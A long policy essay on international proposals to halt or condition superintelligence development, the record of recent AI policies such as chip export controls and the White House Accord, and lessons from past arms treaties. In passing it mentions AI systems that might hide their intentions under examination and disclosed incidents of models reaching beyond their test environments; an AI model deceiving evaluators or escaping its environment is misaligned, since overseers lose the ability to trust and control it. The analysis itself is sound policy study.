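| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

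The worrying cases are mid-sized clusters. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about four months, and GPT-4 was the first model to exceed that level. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a government that wanted to cheat might have plenty of chips that appear in no official register. The draft's timetable is also optimistic. Countries would have 120 days to declare and consolidate every covered cluster, but registering the smallest is expected to take two years, according to an appendix.

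Scher and colleagues reply that a cheater would have to evade many kinds of detection at once. Satellites can detect the buildings, their waste heat and their power lines. Sales records show who bought the chips, and even secret government programmes probably bought theirs through traceable channels. A hidden project also needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom could report it in exchange for asylum. This argument is convincing for very large data centres, but detecting a cluster of 1,000 chips would depend largely on someone reporting it.

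A project of that size would probably be far from superintelligence with the algorithms of 2025. A training limit leaves some margin because a dangerous project would have to go well beyond it, but better algorithms could eliminate that margin.

### Better algorithms and the ban on research

The computing power needed to train a model of given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. A model that takes two years to train on 16 H100s, a number that owners don't have to declare, would then take three days. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP five years earlier.

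Governments could respond by lowering the limits each year, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable, so they propose restricting research instead. Member countries would ban or closely supervise work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training a model across many sites. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

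Even an imperfect ban could make a big difference. If it slowed the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of 14 over ten years instead of 59,000. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven on its own, and a jump like that would give inspectors little warning.

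Scher and colleagues argue that a ban on research could be enforced because few people would need watching. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Each country would interview these researchers, keep track of where they work and punish violations. American and Chinese auditors would work inside the riskiest organisations. They say most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed, and that governments could pay them to do something else, as an international programme did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

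However, the critical few hundred are the people who can build a frontier model today. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The authors admit that a new approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Counting researchers also becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research, since someone with a downloaded model and some legal chips may not need many colleagues.

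Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who argued against a long pause in 2023, thinks that stopping algorithmic progress would take an unprecedented monitoring system and police force, because so much of that progress comes from small experiments and freely shared papers. MIRI's plan would monitor researchers instead of home computers. This would affect far fewer people, but it would restrict what they may study and publish, and American courts have never settled whether the government may classify ideas that private citizens develop on their own. MIRI says it is "not excited" about restricting research but sees no other way to make the training limit last.

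### Countries that stay out or leave

Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "protective actions". These would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and airstrikes on data centres.

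The obvious danger of a strike is war. Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured strike, but a country that never joined would not be bound by that promise and might have nuclear weapons. An attacker could also be wrong about the target. Under the draft, members are to assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a large but harmless training run would count as an attempt to build it. The Executive Council would review each strike afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

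Scher and colleagues answer that countries which understood the danger would use force whatever a treaty said. They think clear rules would deter offenders better and make the power to attack harder to abuse, since an attacker would have to state its targets publicly and stop once the threat was gone. MIRI adds that inspections and a process for settling disputes give frightened governments an alternative to attacking. A treaty that authorises strikes makes war more likely if governments would otherwise ignore superintelligence, but it might make war less likely if they are already considering strikes.

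A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would remain a possible target afterwards. This rule assumes that a government that wants to leave would cooperate in its own disarmament. Scher and colleagues call this "challenging" and mention that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building weapons.

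They suggest stronger measures that members could add, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Destroying all AI chips would be safer still, because a country that broke away might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The authors decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI. As a result, a large country that left the treaty or expelled the inspectors could start training soon afterwards.

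### What the halt has to achieve

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for resuming open to debate, but suggest several:

- alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence
- governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
- a single, globally monitored project does the work cautiously

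World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. All this could take decades. The authors say a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

A longer halt has more chances to fail. If the agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure), it would have a 77% chance of lasting five years but only a 36% chance of lasting twenty. Leaders might also suspect that someone was secretly building superintelligence. They would then have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build their own, a dilemma that Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

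A halt also makes some alignment research harder, because researchers would have only weak systems to study, and methods that work on those may fail on strong ones. The technical body could help by permitting larger training runs for safety evaluations, but each exception would bring back some of the danger. Twenty extra years could be extremely valuable if alignment depends mainly on theory or on understanding existing models better, but the halt may mostly postpone the problem if alignment depends on experiments with more capable systems.

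### A halt that never ends, or ends badly

Barnett's main worry is that a pause might never end. He gave a 10–50% chance that society will impose restrictions with no fixed expiry date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Some moratoriums have been short, such as the one biologists adopted on recombinant DNA in 1974, but others became lasting bans. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

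Barnett expects AI to follow the second pattern if governments demand proof of safety before resuming. An AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so nobody may be able to prove it safe for decades, or even centuries. People who oppose AI for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, would also lobby to keep the ban.

We can't judge from a handful of moratoriums how likely a halt is to become permanent, but the terms of MIRI's draft do favor permanence. The United States and China would both have to agree to loosen the halt, so either could keep it in place. However, members would review the agreement every three years, and either power could end it in practice by leaving. Scher and colleagues defend the open-ended design by arguing that leaders can shorten a long halt later if alignment proves easy.

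How bad a permanent halt would be depends on the danger it prevents. Someone as pessimistic as Soares would consider it a success, despite its serious drawbacks. Barnett thinks catastrophe is much less likely and gives more weight to the wealth and medical progress that people would lose, so in his view an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good.

**A rush at the end.** If chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, developers could use them all at once when it ends, and AI might improve suddenly. Barnett thinks this "overhang" grows with the length of the pause, and that fear of it could persuade governments never to lift the ban. MIRI's draft would reduce the overhang by restricting research into better chips and letting the council cap chip production. If the agreement ended as planned, a single monitored project could then develop AI slowly. A sudden collapse is more dangerous,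 because rival countries would still have their data centres and strong reasons to hurry.

The agreement would concentrate power by giving two governments a veto over advanced AI worldwide, along with lists of chips and researchers that an authoritarian leader could misuse. Barnett fears that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades would require something close to a global police state, and that the damage to political culture would outlast it. He would accept even that to stop a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he found the evidence for one too abstract.

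Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. The comparison is fair, but it applies only if someone solves alignment. If AI stays too weak to dominate anyone, the treaty would impose the burden of surveillance without preventing such a concentration of power.

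### A treaty that waits for danger signs

In a late 2024 essay in Time, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would halt development only if AI came too close to escaping human control. Scholefield and colleagues later filled in the details. From the start, developers of models above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. Government AI safety institutes would test each model at intervals during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the country concerned would have to pause the work.

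This treaty needs much less political will because it doesn't require governments to give up a profitable technology before they see danger. It also doesn't depend on them keeping up a halt for decades from the outset, and it doesn't ban research. It still works only if the United States and China join, the threshold catches the dangerous models, and inspectors can trace chips.

In exchange, it assumes that tests will detect the danger in time, that the institutes will be willing to announce it, and that governments will stop a project just when it looks most valuable. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption may not hold, because small changes in a test's wording can change a model's results a lot and nobody can foresee every dangerous ability. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

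The essay in Time suggests allowing a general AI system if its developer can show that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002% a year, a standard it takes from nuclear reactors. Nobody currently knows how to show that a model's risk is 0.002% rather than 0.2%.

A failed test might not persuade anyone either. Scholefield and colleagues report that the researcher Luca Righetti suggested designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. But novices in Active Site's trial of laboratory skills had eight weeks, and a company could make a lot of progress in that time unless it had to wait for the result.

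MIRI's team rejects waiting for similar reasons. If the warning comes from a dangerous model, governments will have to stop people from using or stealing that model as well as from training another. More chips will have spread by then, and some may be in secret facilities. Without a ban on research, better algorithms will also have reduced the number of chips a cheater needs. In the website version, the team writes that they "are not confident the situation will get much clearer before it's too late". But if the signs do come early and clearly, the conditional treaty provides most of the safety with much less sacrifice.

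### Where most of the doubt lies

Finding the largest data centres is the least doubtful step in MIRI's plan, because they are hard to hide. Most of the doubt is about whether the United States and China would keep cooperating, whether restrictions on research would hold, and whether researchers would solve alignment during the halt.

The answer to the alignment question affects the other two. If researchers need five years, the two governments have to get along for only that long, and a research ban that lets some work through might be good enough. If they need thirty, then even if algorithms became only 1.3 times as efficient each year, they would end up about 2,600 times as efficient, so a legal training run could produce a model that would have taken more than 10^27 FLOP when the treaty began. For the conditional treaty, the largest doubt is whether a test would reveal the danger while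 governments could still stop it.

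## What have AI policies already adopted achieved?

AI policies adopted since 2022 have had some effects, but adoption alone has rarely achieved what supporters hoped for. The four policies below are prominent examples rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often AI policies fall short.

| Policy | Adopted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on exports of AI chips to China | October 2022 | In force, but covering rented chips abroad only since November 2026 |
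| US reporting rule for large training runs | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | 2024 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Voluntary, with its first deadlines on 31 December |

### Evidence that the chip controls worked

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Officials wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons programmes and to preserve an American lead. They did not promise that the controls would prevent an AI catastrophe, although Amodei and Aschenbrenner later argued that an American lead could help prevent one.

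The best evidence for the controls is how little computing power China's own chip industry can supply. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite photographs to estimate how much heat its cooling units could remove, and therefore how much power its computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

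Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger data centre has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C has roughly 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, or between 3% and 12% counting only the uncertainty in the Horinger figure. The report projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

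China has plenty of electricity for data centres, so chips are the scarcer input. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, which makes fewer and less powerful chips. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, which the United States also restricts. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

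These figures describe the gap with the controls in place. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This assumes Chinese companies would be allowed to buy that many and Nvidia could supply them, but it suggests that the controls keep a very large amount of computing power from China.

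The Horinger comparison is weaker evidence about the October 2022 rules in particular. Earlier American sanctions had already cut Huawei off from TSMC, its main chipmaker, in 2020. American companies have also spent enormous sums on data centres, so some of the gap would probably exist even if China could buy every chip it wanted. Comparing the largest site in one country with a large site in another is also weak evidence about national totals.

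### Evidence that they did not

Companies began working around the controls almost at once. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of them, the H800. The Commerce Department restricted the H800 in October 2023. In 2025 the government stopped sales of another Nvidia chip made for China, the H20, then allowed them again within months. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States had to resume sales to get China to resume shipments of critical materials. If a government can trade away a control in a negotiation, the control may not last as long as the danger it addresses.

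The larger gap was that the rules restricted shipments of chips to China but didn't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a data centre in another country. Similar leakage could undermine a treaty. Renting across borders also makes maps of computing power misleading. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States hosted about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China about 15%, but those shares don't account for who uses the machines.

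The US government addressed the rental of computing power just over four years after the first chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop people from circumventing the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

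Nobody has published a good estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rented. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that the agency gave no figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't know how companies evade its controls unless cloud providers must identify their customers.

One company's expectations suggest that the amount was large. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas. Opponents of the controls can point out that a leading Chinese laboratory depended on American chips the whole time the controls were supposed to deny them. Supporters can reply that the controls should work much better now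 that they cover rentals. Both inferences are reasonable, but the forecast comes from people with an interest in the rule, and the rule is too new for anyone to know whether the forecast is right.

Chinese companies also learned to do more with fewer chips. SemiAnalysis describes how they process many requests at once and split the work of running a model across different machines. It also reports that DeepSeek still ran most of its services on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed its next model. That dependence has since weakened. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines in detail.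 But in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

The two sides are partly judging different outcomes. The controls have almost certainly reduced the number of advanced chips in China, so someone who wanted to limit the country's total computing power can call the policy a success. But Chinese companies still build models that are only some months behind the best American ones, so the policy hasn't kept near-frontier AI out of China.

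It is harder to judge whether the controls raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. A larger lead might let American companies be more careful, if they choose to use it that way. But the controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip supply, which would be harder for inspectors to track under a treaty like MIRI's.

### The reporting rule that lasted 15 months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. The rule was meant to let officials learn about dangerous abilities early enough to respond, and it didn't limit what companies could build.

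The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) says that federal agencies completed on schedule every action the order required within 270 days. This record of administrative work doesn't show whether officials learned anything that made AI safer.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Probably no model released while the order was in force had crossed the 10^26 threshold, but models of that size began to appear within weeks of the repeal. Companies may still have reported their plans for those models, since the order also covered planned training.

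Fifteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Officials might have received much of the same information anyway, at least from companies that wanted a good relationship with the government.

Some of the policy has returned in other forms. In September 2025 California passed a law that uses the same 10^26 threshold and requires developers to report serious safety incidents. A federal order in June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the arrangement doesn't let the government block a launch.

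The 2023 Metaculus workshop's question about mandatory reporting covered only whether the government would adopt it, so the repeal did not change the answer. To inform policy, a forecast would have to estimate how likely the rule was to still be in force when dangerous models arrived.

### Europe's postponed duties

A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, so advocates often prefer legislation. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, is much harder to repeal. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, check the quality of their data and make sure people can oversee the system.

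Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, with another year for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and many companies lobbied for more time. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The National Law Review reported that month that the amendment delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

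The law may have had some effect before its duties apply, because companies prepare for rules they expect. That effect may have been smaller than if they had believed the original dates. Either way, comparing AI harms in Europe before and after 2024 will show very little about the high-risk duties, because no company has yet had to follow them.

We also learn little about catastrophe from the delay, because the high-risk rules mostly protect people from unfair or faulty decisions. A separate part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A campaigner who says that "the AI Act" reduces the risk of catastrophe should therefore say which part they mean and when it applies.

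### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the newest of the four policies and the only one without legal force. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Official statements now list xAI under SpaceX.

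*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process. The companies also agreed to stop their models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. They had reason to, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

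Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Its original text had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force agreed to some deadlines with the companies on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
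- **By 31 January 2027**, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

None of these dates had arrived by 6 December, so it was too early to say whether the companies would keep their promises. Even meeting the deadlines wouldn't show that the accord works. A company can hire an auditor by 31 December before any auditing has begun, and Stan points out that no date has been set for finishing an audit.

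Some signatories would have done part of this anyway. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024. The accord has no direct effect on companies that didn't sign, including Microsoft, Amazon and every developer in China.

Voluntary promises can also weaken when a competitor is less careful. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without such safeguards.

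Mengesha's main criticism is that company policies concentrate on prevention and barely cover how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together if it failed. If a company faced 100 independent incidents and had a 99% chance of stopping each one, it would have only a 37% chance of stopping them all. Mengesha suggests a public registry where companies and agencies file plans for specific emergencies in advance, so that they can find gaps and conflicts between the plans. The paper doesn't test whether a registry would help.

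### What researchers have measured

Much of the published evidence on AI policy covers whether policies were carried out. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) tracks 103 recommendations from the Trump administration's 2025 plan and finds them at various stages of progress. This helps show whether agencies did what they were told, but an agency can carry out a recommendation that has no benefit.

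A few researchers have measured compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company with good but secret security would get a zero, so the scores may understate what companies did. The scores may also overstate the commitments' effect, because a company gets full credit for things it would have done anyway.

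Estimating a policy's effect requires comparing the companies it reached with companies it didn't. The new rule on rented chips might allow such a comparison. Suppose that over the next two years the time between Moonshot's major releases grows from six months to twelve, while similar companies with secure access to chips keep releasing models every six months. The rule would then probably have added about six months to the time between Moonshot's releases, unless something else had slowed the company down. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences, and it works best when the two groups were following the same trend before the policy began.

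Since neither group has had an AI catastrophe, an analyst would also need a theory of how slower Chinese releases change the danger. American companies might feel less pressure to rush, or they might feel safe enough to spend less on security. China might become more or less willing to negotiate a joint slowdown. The measured delay would be six months in each case, but the risk of catastrophe could rise, fall or barely change.

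We can learn more from the four policies about the earlier steps in a policy's chain. A proposed ban on superintelligence would raise the same practical questions: whether it covers rented computing power, whether the next government can revoke it, whether its duties start on time, and whether anyone can punish a company that ignores it. An advocate who answers these questions has a better case that the ban would stop companies from building superintelligence, although none of the four policies has required companies to give up anything so valuable.

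## What happened when arms agreements were said to end a danger?

None of the four agreements below ended the danger its supporters had in mind, though two probably reduced or delayed it. Governments signed them between 1928 and 1994, so, unlike recent AI policies, they have had time to succeed or fail.

### The Kellogg-Briand Pact

Fifteen countries signed the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War*, better known as the Kellogg-Briand Pact, in Paris on 27 August 1928. They condemned war as a way of settling disputes, agreed to "renounce it, as an instrument of national policy", and promised to settle all their conflicts peacefully. The pact had no inspectors and no court. Its only penalty was that a country that went to war would lose the treaty's benefits, so the signatories relied mainly on public opinion to restrain governments. Each country also kept the right to defend itself and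 to decide what counted as self-defence.

Japan, Italy and Germany were among the fifteen original signatories. According to Carnegie Council's *Was the 1928 Paris Peace Pact really a failure?* (2018), Japan invaded China in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. Nobody needed inspectors to detect these violations, but the pact did not commit the other signatories to respond.

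Hathaway and Shapiro (2017), in *The Internationalists*, defend the pact on different grounds. Before 1928, a country that won territory in a war usually became its lawful owner. After the pact, they argue, conquest no longer gave valid title, and other governments could refuse to recognise it, as the United States did with Japan's gains in Manchuria. Just Security quotes their boldest claim, that the pact was "among the most transformative events of human history". According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXI 15*, they concede that the pact took time to have an effect and that institutions created after the Second World War also helped, but they consider the pact the crucial precondition for those institutions. So they claim that the pact was necessary for the later decline in conquest, not that it was sufficient.

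Conquest became very rare after 1945, but it is much less clear whether the Kellogg-Briand Pact caused this. The journalist Max Boot saw a more gradual trend, over centuries, towards restrictions on warfare. The political scientist Stephen Walt replied to Hathaway and Shapiro's book in an article titled *There's Still No Reason to Think the Kellogg-Briand Pact Accomplished Anything*. The timing is a problem for the book's argument, because an enormous wave of conquest soon followed the pact, and the decline began only when the United Nations Charter, nuclear weapons and American military dominance had also arrived. The pact achieved little if the victors of 1945 would have outlawed conquest anyway, but it may have achieved a lot if they needed the precedent.

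The pact almost certainly made no difference to whether the Second World War happened. Even if Hathaway and Shapiro's defence of the pact is correct, it supports a much weaker claim than the one in the pact's text.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States announced in November 1969 that it would give up biological weapons. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972, and that Britain, which had already abandoned its own programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

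People at the time made different promises about the Biological Weapons Convention. In its preamble, which the National Academies reprint, the members declare that they are determined "to exclude completely the possibility" of anyone using germs or toxins as weapons. President Nixon told the Senate that the convention provided for "the actual elimination of an entire class of weapons", according to a Federation of American Scientists history of the negotiations. The British minister David Ennals was more careful, saying on the day the convention came into force that it would "reduce the possibility of biological weapons being used", according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA.

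The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, but each government polices itself. A country that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. France abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the text, partly because it thought the international controls were inadequate, and China called the convention a "sham". But according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, arms control specialists largely believed biological warfare "had been removed from the scene".

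Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Soviet leaders decided to build a large new biological weapons programme at about the time Nixon was closing the American one. They wanted to exploit new biotechnology, including genetic engineering, and continued after signing the Biological Weapons Convention.

In spring 1979, workers at an anthrax plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours without a filter, and the wind carried spores over a ceramics factory and nearby homes. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the official Soviet count of 96 anthrax cases and 66 deaths, but the true number is unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

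The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Documents and commentary published by the National Security Archive show that this explanation still had support in 1989. American intelligence analysts soon suspected a weapons plant, partly because satellite images showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. But Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, was sceptical, and told a Senate hearing that year that the evidence supported the Soviet account. Foreign investigators could not visit the city to check.

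In 1990 the American and British governments formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. Soviet officials wrote a denial. The deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, told the weapons scientist who delivered it, "I know that none of what is written here is true," according to a book presentation from the University of Maryland (2013).

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted the violation to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 and to the public that May. Meselson's team could then visit. The victims' tissue showed that they had inhaled the anthrax, and nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. The Soviet Union had already moved the work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and built a plant there that could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

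After an accident killed dozens of people in a large city, it took 13 years and the collapse of the Soviet state to settle whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Inspections would probably have shortened the argument but might not have ended it, because the treaty permits defensive research. Meselson estimated that a gram of spores or less had leaked, an amount a defensive laboratory might hold, while American analysts thought it must have been pounds.

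Inspections might also have reassured the Soviet side. In the late 1960s, the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's view that this may have strengthened Soviet leaders' belief that the Americans had never stopped their programme.

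Without the Biological Weapons Convention, the arsenals of the 1970s would probably have been much the same. The United States and Britain had given up their weapons before it existed, and the Soviet Union ignored it. The convention may have had more influence since. No government today openly claims to have biological weapons, and the convention gave the United States and Britain a legal basis for their complaint in 1990. It also made a secret American revival harder to justify. These benefits are real but difficult to measure, and they are closer to what Ennals promised than to what Nixon promised.

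### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

By 1994 North Korea had a working reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, and it was building two much larger ones. In October the Clinton administration negotiated a deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze these facilities and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitor the freeze. In return it would get shipments of fuel oil, two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and better relations with the United States.

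In *Remarks on the Nuclear Agreement With North Korea*, Clinton (1994) said the deal would help to achieve "an end to the threat of nuclear proliferation on the Korean Peninsula". This wording was cautious, and Clinton called the agreement a first step, but also said that it "does not rely on trust" because the IAEA would certify compliance. That was true of the reactors at Yongbyon. But Clinton described a freeze of North Korea's "existing" programme and inspections of all "existing" facilities, and inspectors had no general right to search for new ones.

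Critics immediately saw another weakness. *The Clinton Nuclear Deal with Pyongyang* (Plunk, 1994) quoted a press report in which American officials conceded that, for much of the next decade, North Korea could abandon the deal and still have the basic fuel for bombs.

The plutonium freeze held for eight years, but during that time North Korea secretly began acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, another way to make material for a bomb. North Korea had promised in the *Agreed Framework* to take steps to implement an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment, but the inspectors were monitoring its plutonium.

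American officials confronted North Korea about uranium in October 2002, and the deal collapsed within months. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its first nuclear test, in October 2006, used plutonium. The response to the uranium programme had ended the freeze on plutonium production, which was the more immediate danger. People still disagree about who was most to blame. North Korea had cheated, but the promised reactors were also years behind schedule, and many American politicians had never liked the deal.

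The framework probably delayed a North Korean arsenal. In testimony republished by the Nautilus Institute (2015), an American official told Congress that the programme could have produced hundreds of kilograms of plutonium by the end of the 1990s. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one weapon, so even 200 kg could have made about 25. Most of the plutonium would have come from the two larger reactors, which North Korea never finished.

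The official was defending the deal and describing North Korea's potential, so the figure is probably near the high end. American intelligence also thought that North Korea might have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs before the freeze. The framework may therefore have delayed a large stockpile more than it delayed the first bomb. Its effect also depends on what it is compared with. The Clinton administration had considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, which might have stopped the programme for longer but could have started a war that killed a great many people.

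The delay was temporary. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has the best record of the four. It came into force in 1970, and more than 190 countries have joined. Members without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

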